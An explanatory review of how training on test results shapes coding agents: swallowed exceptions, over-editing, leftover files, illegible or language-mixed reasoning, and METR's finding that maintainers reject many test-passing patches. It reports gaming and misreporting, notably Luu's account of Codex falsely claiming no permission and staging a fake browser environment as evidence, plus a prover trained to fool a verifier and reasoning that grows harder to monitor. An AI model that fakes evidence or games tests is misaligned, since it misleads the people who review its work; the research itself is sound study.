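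A third habit is creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished, which Cursor includes in its list of penalties. Cursor doesn't say how often this happened. An outcome reward could easily produce this habit, since writing a plan early in a rollout may keep the agent from missing a step, but ticking off the last item after the last edit cannot change a test result. A user who sees an open item has to find out whether the agent skipped the work or just didn't update the list.

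### Code that refuses to fail

In October 2025, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", even in extremely unlikely cases. An exception is a signal that a program raises when something goes wrong, and it stops the program unless other code catches it. Karpathy included a mock example of an agent dividing one number by another with absurd caution. One person replied that recent models even replace unexpected values with fake ones so that a function can never fail.

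The catch-all handler from the settings example is a typical case:

```python
def load_settings(path):
    try:
        return parse(read(path))
    except Exception:
        return DEFAULTS
```

This handler hides typos in the file, but it also silently returns the default settings when the program lacks permission to read the file or when someone later breaks the parsing function. The maintainer then gets a bug report about something else. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) says that signaling errors explicitly prevents hard-to-diagnose failures downstream and lets the calling code handle them as needed.

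Whether the handler helps an agent pass depends on the hidden tests. Take a patch that is otherwise correct. Let $a$ be the chance that some test uses an input that would crash the plain version but for which the fallback value is acceptable. Let $b$ be the chance that some test expects an error that the handler would swallow. The plain version passes with probability $1-a$ and the version with the handler passes with probability $1-b$, so

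$$q_1 - q_0 = a - b$$

If $a$ is 3% and $b$ is 1%, the handler has a two-point advantage, and training will slowly make it more common. If the project tests its error messages thoroughly, $b$ is larger and the habit should decline.

In many projects, error handling may rarely affect whether an agent's code passes the tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents and found that tests missed error-handling code more consistently than any other kind. The miss rates reached 86.0% in Java and 81.0% in Python. A handler that no test runs can't change the test result, so the outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages it. These pull requests were to real projects, and the test suites used in training may cover error handling better or worse.

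Measurements of the habit vary widely with the model and the task. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in working Python functions and collected 8,195 repairs that passed the tests, all written by five frontier models. GPT-5.5 then labelled the repairs using a fixed codebook. Their figures imply that about a quarter of the repairs added broad validation, checks or fallbacks beyond the fix. Such additions appeared in 0.1% of the repairs that were no larger than necessary and in 67.5% of the largest ones.

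*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) reports the opposite problem in scripts that older chat models wrote for construction safety, treating the absence of error handling as a defect. Across 150 prompts, only 3.3% of GPT-4o-Mini's scripts contained any error handling, compared with 21.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Programmers also disagree about the right amount. One reply to Karpathy praised Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its defensive TypeScript, after earlier versions had swallowed so many exceptions. Simply counting error-handling blocks doesn't distinguish useful checks that report a problem clearly from handlers that hide it.

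None of these measurements compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. Karpathy blames that stage, but in the same sentence he says he doesn't know what the labs are doing in it. His explanation is an experienced user's conjecture, and the formula above shows only that it could be right.

### Rewriting what already worked

Extra checks are one form of a broader habit that Zhu and colleagues call over-editing, which means fixing a bug correctly but changing more code than the fix requires. In one of their examples, a boundary value is off by one, and changing a single line makes the function pass all five of its tests. GPT-5.4's version passed the same tests, but it deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversion, handling of missing values and resampling of the curve. Among the frontier models whose five attempts at this bug all passed, the median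 number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

A smaller illustration shows what this does to a review. The bug is that a loop skips the last row:

```diff
-for i in range(len(rows) - 1):
-    total += rows[i].price
+if rows is None:
+    rows = []
+prices = [float(getattr(r, "price", 0) or 0) for r in rows]
+total = sum(prices)
```

Deleting "- 1" would have been enough. The reviewer now has to decide whether a missing price should count as zero, which nobody had asked about.

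To measure the habit, Zhu and colleagues took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with tests and reference solutions. They damaged each reference solution in one or two places and kept it only if it then failed the tests. Reversing the damage gives a known small repair, and in half of the tasks that repair changes a single token. The measure of distance is the number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If $C$ is the damaged code, $G$ the known repair and $M$ the model's repair, the excess is

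$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

The functions average 110 tokens. If the model's version is the same length, an excess of 0.30 means about 33 token changes that the known repair doesn't need. The calculation ignores comments, which a reviewer also has to read.

Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model had written them. When most of them agreed on which repair was easier to review, they chose the one with the smaller excess in 94.8% of cases. A high excess can also mean that the model found a different but reasonable fix. In a separate check of 100 high-excess repairs, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear.

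Models differed widely in how much they over-edited. Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning passed 91.8% of tasks with an average excess of 0.07, whereas GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting passed 82.3% with an excess of 0.30. Extended reasoning reduced unnecessary edits in some models and increased them in others. The difficulty of the bug doesn't explain the habit. Among the bug types that Zhu and colleagues associate most with over-editing, errors in list-slice bounds had the highest pass rate (87.4%) and the largest excess (0.35).

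Some of the changes affect what the program does. Zhu and colleagues labelled the 530 passing repairs with the largest excess, and 34.7% of them altered the function's outputs or side effects. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to fix a script that writes one record per line, and the repaired script wrote a single JSON array instead. The tests still passed, but any program that reads the file line by line would break.

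All of these repairs came from single requests to a model, not from agents working in a harness with a project's own instructions. In the Hacker News discussion *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, the programmer Simon Willison said he hadn't seen the problem in Claude Code or Codex for quite a while. Another participant pointed out that programmers have long been advised to tidy up code while working on it but seldom did, and are now discovering the drawbacks because models do. Both comments are users' impressions, but Willison's is a reason not to assume that results from bare models apply to current products.

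### Leftover files and duplicated code

Patches from complete agent systems are also larger than developers' patches. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) took the submissions of 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in November 2025 and compared each successful patch with the developer's own. In the median system, patches changed 122% more lines and added more branching, scoring 44% higher on a standard measure of code complexity.

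Part of the excess consists of files that nobody requested. A summary of such a patch might read:

```
settings/loader.py     |  2 ++
reproduce_crash.py     | 31 +++++++++++++
test_fix_final.py      | 54 ++++++++++++++++++++++
```

Writing a script that reproduces the crash helps the agent find the fault and check the repair, so an outcome reward should favour writing it. Deleting the script afterwards has no effect on the hidden tests, so, as with the unfinished to-do list, the reward does not encourage tidying up. A reviewer then has to open each extra file to see whether the project needs it. Extra files also make the patch larger, and *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) lists patch size among the reasons why maintainers rejected pull requests by Claude Code.

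Leftover files depend heavily on the harness, however. Luo and colleagues counted the successful patches that touched tests or reproduction scripts, and five of their systems used the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet:

| System | Successful patches | With test or reproduction files |
|---|---|---|
| Lingxi | 373 | 0 |
| Moatless | 354 | 4 |
| Augment | 352 | 38 |
| SWE-agent | 333 | 43 |
| Refact | 372 | 200 |

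The software around the model determined whether the files reached the reviewer, whatever the model had learned in training. The counts also overstate the problem somewhat. SWE-bench stores the developer's tests separately from the fix, so a new test that a maintainer would welcome counts as excess.

The evidence on duplicated code is much thinner. Luo and colleagues drew up a list of ways in which patches become needlessly large, based on earlier research. It includes adding helper functions that nobody needs, reimplementing something the framework already provides, and catching an error in the calling code instead of fixing its cause. But they used the list to generate bloated patches for training a model that shortens them, and did not count how often agents do these things. For example, an agent might write its own function for reading a file safely although the project already has one:

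```python
def _read_text_safe(path):      # the project has utils.read_text()
    with open(path, encoding="utf-8") as f:
        return f.read()
```

An agent that writes its own version of an existing function doesn't have to search for the original, and changes to the new version can't break other code that uses the original. Both effects could raise the pass rate a little. But the maintainer ends up with two functions that do the same job and will eventually fix a bug in only one of them.

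### Do larger edits help an agent pass?

Most of the direct evidence suggests that larger edits pass less often than smaller ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if training strengthens over-editing because it helps the agent pass. When Zhu and colleagues added an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible, excess editing fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, averaged over 50 combinations of model and settings. Without the instruction, the four settings that passed at least 90% of tasks all had an excess below 0.08, while the four with the lowest pass rates all exceeded 0.26.

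Luo and colleagues found that the 12 systems that solved the most tasks wrote larger patches than the 12 that solved the fewest (223% larger than the developers' patches, compared with 118%). Other differences between the systems may explain this, such as repeated revision, which was associated with much larger patches. Luo and colleagues also found no benefit from explicit instructions to keep patches small, but that finding came from comparing different systems, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave the same models both versions of the request.

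In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 repairs for each task from the models they were about to train, and correlated passing with having fewer edited lines. The correlation was 0.13 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.14 for one with 9 billion, so smaller edits passed slightly more often. On the simplest version of the account, training on test results should therefore have made edits smaller.

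In several experiments, edits grew instead. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded two small models only for correct repairs, in Python and in the hardware language Verilog. Accuracy rose during training, and so did the number of edited lines relative to the length of the program. For the 7-billion-parameter model on Verilog, the overall pass rate rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of attempts that passed and were small, meaning they changed no more than the reference fix, fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. In Python, the same model's pass rate rose from 86.3% to 89.8%, while its share of small, correct repairs fell from 60.7% to 47.4%. The model made fewer of these repairs in absolute terms, so newly solved tasks can't explain the declines.

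Zhan and colleagues obtained a more mixed result. They trained on programs with a single faulty line and rewarded only passing. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. On separate test tasks, the two smaller models edited fewer lines after training than before, although a smaller share of their edited lines was necessary:

| Model | Tasks passed | Lines edited | Edited lines that were necessary | Correct programs left alone |
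|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.5% → 55.1% | 15.3 → 13.8 | 35.8% → 30.0% | 30.6% → 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.2% → 63.9% | 13.7 → 11.9 | 43.9% → 41.7% | 36.6% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.9% → 76.3% | 7.4 → 7.9 | 49.8% → 43.2% | 31.1% → 26.9% |

Zhan and colleagues report that their models were already changing between 7 and 15 lines to fix one-line bugs before training with a test-only reward began, and that this training changed the number only modestly. These figures are not enough to support their claim that the test-only reward is the root cause of over-editing. An earlier round of reinforcement learning could still be responsible, since the starting models had already been through other training.

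Zhu and colleagues also compared a model trained on correctness alone with one whose reward favoured small edits as well. The correctness-only model's repairs had an excess of 0.189, against 0.050 for the other model, and it passed fewer tasks (73.5% against 78.2%). The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it shows that a correctness reward leaves edits large, but not that it makes them larger.

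Training could enlarge edits even if small ones pass more often overall, because a larger edit may still raise the chance of passing when the agent hasn't found the fault. Suppose that in 50 of 100 rollouts the agent finds the faulty line, changes only that line, and passes 90% of the time. In the other 50, it doesn't find the line. In half of those it tries a small change anyway and passes 10% of the time, and in the other half it rewrites the function and passes 30% of the time. Overall, small edits pass 63% of the time and rewrites only 30%. But when the agent hasn't found the fault, rewriting triples its chance of passing, so the update strengthens rewriting in those cases. If the habit then spreads through the shared parameters to cases where the agent does know which line is wrong, edits will grow there too. Ke and colleagues interpret their results similarly, as a model making large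 changes to reach a correct program without having located the error. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

The effect of the reward is easier to trace when the code has no bug. Zhan and colleagues asked three models to debug 1,512 correct programs, and after training on test results, all three left fewer of them unchanged. Every program in the training set had a bug, so changing nothing always scored 0, and any edit with some chance of passing was better. The trained models made more unnecessary changes but broke fewer of the correct programs than before. The habit also appears in a larger model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Zhan and colleagues tested but did not train, left only 48% of the correct programs unchanged. Training tasks in the SWE-bench format also include only code that needs a change, because a task qualifies only if its tests fail on the original code.

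## Why can agents' notes, reports and reasoning become hard to read?

A coding agent writes a lot of text besides code, and only some of it is for people. Its chain of thought and progress summaries become part of the input for its next steps. People read the final report and the pull-request description.

Good reasoning and summaries help the model pass the tests, so an outcome reward pushes them towards whatever works best for the model. The reward does not directly shape the final report. If reports get worse during this training, it may be partly because the model writes them in the style it developed for its own use.

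### Summaries that only the model has to understand

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks Composer 2 works from its own summaries. On hard tasks it often summarises several times. The final reward also applies to the summaries, so training favours those the model can continue from well, whether or not they are clear to a person. Cursor found that these self-summaries led to fewer errors than a separate summarising prompt and used far fewer tokens.

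For the settings-file bug, a useful summary might look like this invented example:

```
loader:14 dies on "", None ok. export:88 needs the err
-> guard in load(), not parse(). 3/4 green, left: BOM.
```

The model can continue from these two lines. A user checking on the work has to guess that "BOM" means a settings file that starts with an invisible marker character, and that one test for this case still fails. Suppose the agent passes 62% of the time when it continues from notes like these and 60% of the time from full sentences. The training update then favours the notes, however much time the user loses deciphering them.

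Rewarding task success could also favor readable summaries, because the model learned language from text that people wrote for each other and may well be able to use a summary that a person can follow. Cursor compared errors and tokens, but not how well people understood the summaries. The results support the claim that the reward shapes the summaries, but don't show whether they become harder to read.

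### Correct solutions that people struggled to check

An older experiment on mathematics shows the effect on human readers more clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. For each problem, the model wrote one step-by-step solution that served as both its working and its explanation to the reader.

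As accuracy rose, the model began to solve each problem in several ways, one after another. Later in training, its solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, giving them 45 seconds for each. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the model before this training, after 3,000 steps and after 7,000 steps, and from models trained in another way. After dropping four people whose judgements were no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements. People were slower and less accurate on solutions from the trained model. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, says people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The decline was steepest on problems that the model could not solve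 reliably, where checking matters most.

The update rule can explain part of this. Solving a problem in several ways may catch a mistake, so the reward can directly strengthen that habit. It is harder to see how unintelligible text would help. The human result is also difficult to interpret, because a long solution is hard to check within the 45-second limit even if every sentence is clear.

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model, the prover, had to write solutions that the verifier would rate as correct. In its helpful role, the prover's solutions had to be correct, and in its sneaky role they had to be wrong. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest misleading ones.

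The reward that worked best compared the verifier's score for a solution with the average score for its batch. If the score was above average, a helpful prover gained the difference for a correct solution and lost it for a wrong one. If the score was average or lower, the reward was −1 even for a correct solution, so a correct answer with a confusing explanation was penalized.

By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those from before training, and it solved substantially more problems than before. But it solved fewer than the model trained on correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The results also depended on the verifier's size. Training went well when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover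 led to accurate but illegible solutions.

The legibility tax may come partly from the setup, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge, because a single text had to serve both the model and the reader. They suggest letting one model work as it likes while another turns the result into a readable justification. Kim and Lee (2026) develop this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver for correctness, then a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker system can check them. Coding agents already write their working and their final report separately, so in principle their reports could be made clear without making the reasoning worse.

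### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that most published training recipes reward reasoning mainly through the final answer. Researchers seldom test directly whether the reasoning is valid, because no program can mechanically check ordinary prose.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, instead measured how much the answer depends on the reasoning, and whether an outsider could use the reasoning to reach an answer. For the first measure, they cut the reasoning off after $k$ tokens and recorded the probability $p_k$ that the model then gave to its eventual answer. If $p_T$ is the probability after all $T$ tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

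$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

The other measure, sufficiency, is whether the reasoning contains enough information to work out the answer without the question. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from what remains, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

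Researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal importance of the model's reasoning to its answers fell on 19 of them, and the sufficiency of that reasoning for reaching the answer fell on 17. On puzzles that involved transforming a grid of numbers, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan without intermediate results. Both measures reliably improved only where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

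This is probably because the model did not need the reasoning for many of these puzzles. Yu and colleagues trained it again to answer directly, without reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, the direct-answer model scored about 5 points higher on average than the model trained to reason. Where at least one measure had ended up high, the model trained to reason scored 18 points higher. This fits the update rule, since an outcome reward does not directly encourage informative reasoning when the reasoning doesn't affect the answer.

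On eight puzzles where the model's reasoning was very poor, sufficiency fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1 during reinforcement learning. When the model first imitated 64 readable worked explanations by a stronger model, sufficiency ended at about 0.65, and accuracy was also higher. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy. A model could raise its sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when Yu and colleagues removed such copies before scoring.

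These are small models working on puzzles. A coding agent looking for a fault in a large codebase probably depends much more on its reasoning, so its reasoning may be less likely to become vague for this reason.

### When the reasoning switches languages

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct answers and for using the required format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

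For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning for fine-tuning and added a language consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

DeepSeek's language consistency reward is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language, so reasoning with one foreign word in five scores 0.8. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward left mathematics results about the same and slightly lowered coding results. DeepSeek accepted this drop because people prefer reasoning they can read. The reward measures only which language the words are in, so a string of unrelated English words would also get full marks when English is the target.

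*Think Natively* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a language reward was more accurate than one trained with it, but answered every question in English, whatever language the question was in.

It is less clear whether the mixing itself helps. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted switches between Chinese and English in answers to 500 mathematics problems. The shares below are for prompts in Chinese.

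| Model | Latest kind of training | Answers with a language switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and preference training | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning, no language reward | 10.9% |
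| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning, with language reward | 27.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on checked answers triggers language mixing. The Qwen figures support this, although released models can differ in more than one stage of training. Puzzlingly, the DeepSeek model with the consistency reward switched languages more often than the one without it. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token instead of sampling. Even in QwQ-32B-Preview, only about 4% of the tokens were in the other language, and with English prompts only 0.6% of the answers contained a switch.

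They also followed another model through training and saw language mixing increase. Within groups of attempts at the same problem, mixed-language answers scored higher, so GRPO gave them larger advantages. This doesn't yet show that mixing helps, because a model might switch languages in the attempts where it also reasons more thoroughly.

When Li and colleagues stopped QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English in response to Chinese prompts, its accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. They see a practical reason for some switches to English. The word "undefined", for example, is a single token with a precise mathematical sense, whereas the Chinese alternatives take two tokens and are more ambiguous. But the same restriction improved accuracy on fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, which suggests that the model also switched languages where doing so hurt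 its performance.

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* that such results are mixed because the language a model reasons in matters more than switching between languages. Forcing models to reason only in Latin script raised their accuracy on Hindi questions by 44% to 115% compared with letting them choose, and allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing just one of them. A model can therefore benefit from reasoning in a language the user doesn't read, even without mixing languages.

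### Shorthand, drift or noise

Some of the oddest published reasoning comes from o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a joint study that included passages of o3's reasoning such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The word "overshadow" appeared in o3's reasoning up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text.

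Some researchers see such language as a kind of shorthand, like the private notes people write for themselves. Results from a later coding model give this view some support. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them. But they were more frequent when the reasoning was stuck in a loop, where one would not expect an efficient shorthand.

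Drift is another possible explanation. If several wordings work equally well for the model, its usage can change gradually without becoming more or less efficient. The repetitions look more like noise, since writing "disclaim" twice in a row is not concise. One of the researchers behind the joint study later said that the long repetitions came almost entirely from o3's safety training, which followed its training for capabilities. An earlier version without them already used words in unusual senses. If that is right, the outcome reward may explain the drift in meaning but not the long repetitions, which are the most striking examples.

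Researchers also disagree about how typical o3 is. People who have read the reasoning of many models point out that other developers' models, including some more capable than o3, reason in something much closer to ordinary English. They suspect that something peculiar to OpenAI's training explains the difference. Others reply that those developers may have trained their models to reason readably, as DeepSeek did with R1, so clear reasoning in a finished model is weak evidence of what an outcome reward does on its own. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because few developers describe everything they did to the reasoning.

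Researchers could test what the odd words do by replacing them with plain paraphrases partway through the reasoning and letting the model continue. If accuracy falls, the words were useful, but if it stays the same, drift or noise is more likely. Blocking one language in QwQ-32B-Preview was a similar test, and its result depended on the problems.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, had become harder to monitor for signs of misbehaviour. This is not direct evidence that Astra writes in a stranger style than its predecessors, because monitoring can fail even when every sentence is clear, for example if the model leaves out the decisive step.

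### Can a private style reach the final report?

The same parameters produce the agent's reasoning and its report, so an update that makes clipped notes more likely in the reasoning may also make them more likely in the report. The agent can also see its notes when it writes the report and may copy their wording. In the settings example, the user might then read "guard in load(), BOM left" without having seen what it refers to.

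A style can also pass from one model to the next. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They measured language mixing as entropy, which is zero if all the reasoning is in one language. On logic puzzles in six languages, the largest ordinary model they compared had an average entropy of 0.07, while the version that imitated DeepSeek-R1 had 0.23. A new coding agent fine-tuned on an older agent's rollouts could pick up the older agent's style in the same way.

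But models can also learn to write their reasoning and their answers differently. A marker usually separates the two, so the model can use a different style for each. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning mixed languages, but the final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question. They attribute this to training that focuses on the answer and leaves the reasoning unconstrained. The evidence is therefore mostly against language mixing spreading from the reasoning to the answer, though other habits may differ.

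None of these experiments measured the style of both a coding agent's reasoning and its final reports during the same training run, so they don't show that a style developed in private reasoning spreads to reports. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the model's working itself became unreadable, which can happen without a style spreading from one kind of text to another. Composer 2 put its private reasoning in code comments, where readers could see it, but this may not have changed the style of its other writing.

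### Text that was written for people

Programmers complain about the text that agents write for people to read. Boykis (2026), in *Write for people*, says that she can no longer make sense of many pull-request titles and descriptions. Her example of a good description is "Bumped dependencies", which tells any programmer that the change updates some packages. Her bad example is 27 words long and starts with "Performed a scheduled dependency refresh as part of ongoing maintenance practices". The longer version adds that the updates are small, but the reader has to find this among the padding, and the phrase "where applicable" leaves it unclear whether the change also updates indirect dependencies.

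The bad example is grammatical, complete and far too long, so it's hard to see how its style could have spread from the clipped shorthand that the model developed for its private notes. Boykis blames the objective of completing sentences, which is part of pretraining. Judges who prefer longer answers during preference training may also be a cause. Her essay gives one programmer's impression and doesn't measure how common such descriptions are or whether they have become worse.

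A developer can also put the report into the reward. Composer 2's length penalty also counts the tokens in the final message, so padding the report has a direct cost. However, the penalty grows more slowly as a rollout gets longer. For a total length $x$, an extra unit of length costs

$$(1+kx)^{-q}$$

where $k$ and $q$ are positive settings that control the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, chosen here only for illustration, the extra unit costs 0.5 when $x$ is 3 and 0.1 when $x$ is 99. The pressure to keep the report short is therefore weakest after a long rollout, when the user has the most to catch up on. Cursor's rewards for communication could counteract this.

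A clear report can still be false. The study by Gong and colleagues roughly measures this problem in pull-request descriptions, but it doesn't check what an agent says about its own work, such as which tests it ran or whether it reproduced a bug.

Luu describes a false report of that kind in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. He asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change, within a given range of dates, that had introduced a user interface bug. Codex first named a change from after that range, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, and finally a plausible one, which it said it had confirmed with a test.

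Luu asked for a video made in the project's normal browser test environment. Codex said it didn't have permission, which was untrue, and offered a video from a different setup. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried the same thing by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to produce the failure.

This is one user's account of a 2025 model, so it doesn't show how often such things happen or which stage of training was responsible. A reward for persuading a judge might have favoured the fake video, but a reward for test results on the repaired code would not have, because the video doesn't alter the code. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding their prover only for how convincing the small verifier rated its solutions, whether or not they were correct. In the early rounds, the prover learned to write wrong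 solutions that the verifier accepted, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Later verifiers, which had trained on such solutions, were generally harder to fool.

Luu still asks agents for evidence such as videos when a person will review a bug report. In his experience, asking for evidence alone reduces false alarms somewhat, and having separate agents inspect the video and the test code that generated it reduces them further.

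## How far apart are passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer?

One way to measure the proxy gap as a whole, without counting habits one by one, is to show maintainers patches that have already passed the tests and ask whether they would merge them. Tests can pass work that a maintainer would refuse, and they can fail work that a maintainer would accept. Over a set of attempts,

$$\text{pass rate} - \text{acceptable rate} = \text{passed but unacceptable} - \text{failed but acceptable}$$

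where each term is a share of all attempts. The two errors can cancel. If the tests wrongly pass 20% of the attempts and wrongly fail another 20%, the two rates are equal, although the tests have misjudged 40% of the work.

### Maintainers review 296 patches

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of this kind. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches that language models had written for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

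METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects on GitHub, and the maintainers accepted each one or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, though it concedes that the style of some patches may have revealed this. It also made the review more lenient than usual by removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests.

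For its main result, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small side check of 31 failing patches for 27 issues, it found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests.

Maintainers' decisions also vary for reasons unrelated to who wrote the code. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although they judged the average human fix to be about 90% of the way to mergeable. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 100% means "as acceptable as the original fixes". Test scores need no adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests.

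Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that about 58% of the attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%. The adjustment divides that 23% by 0.68, which gives 34%, or 24 points below the 58% that passed. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed.

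Dividing by 0.68 is correct if maintainers sometimes refuse acceptable patches but never accept unacceptable ones. If they also accepted one in ten unacceptable patches, the true share of acceptable work would be about 29%, and the gap about 28 points. The baseline is also uncertain, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. With only 47 human fixes, sampling error alone could put the baseline anywhere from roughly 55% to 81%, and the gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would raise the baseline and make the gap look larger than it is.

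None of this eliminates the gap, which METR found in all three projects (18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest).

### Why maintainers refused patches that passed

For most refusals, the maintainers gave a main reason: the patch did not properly fix the reported problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the last reason concerns how the code reads. When a patch passes without fixing the problem, the tests have missed some behaviour, so part of the 24 points comes from incomplete tests, not style.

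The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without solving the central problem. Claude Opus 4 produced barely more acceptable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

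Code quality and test scores both rose between the two Claude models, so the two can improve together. This doesn't show whether training on test results helped or hurt code quality, because Anthropic may have changed other parts of the training at the same time.

METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to show precisely where the success rate falls to 50%.

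METR calls the evidence that the gap widened over time weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is less than two standard errors from zero. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

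The gap can widen without passing patches getting worse. Suppose maintainers always find six in ten passing patches acceptable. A model that passes 30% of the tasks then has a gap of 12 points, and one that passes 65% has a gap of 26, because there are more passing patches to refuse.

### An earlier study with a list of faults

METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 describes a smaller study with much larger changes. The study used 18 tasks from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the testing library Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

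METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests, excluding runs in which the agent had found the human solution online, and found none ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work each, about a third of the average time for the whole task. The average over all 15 was 42 minutes. METR describes these estimates as very rough because the people making them had not written the original code.

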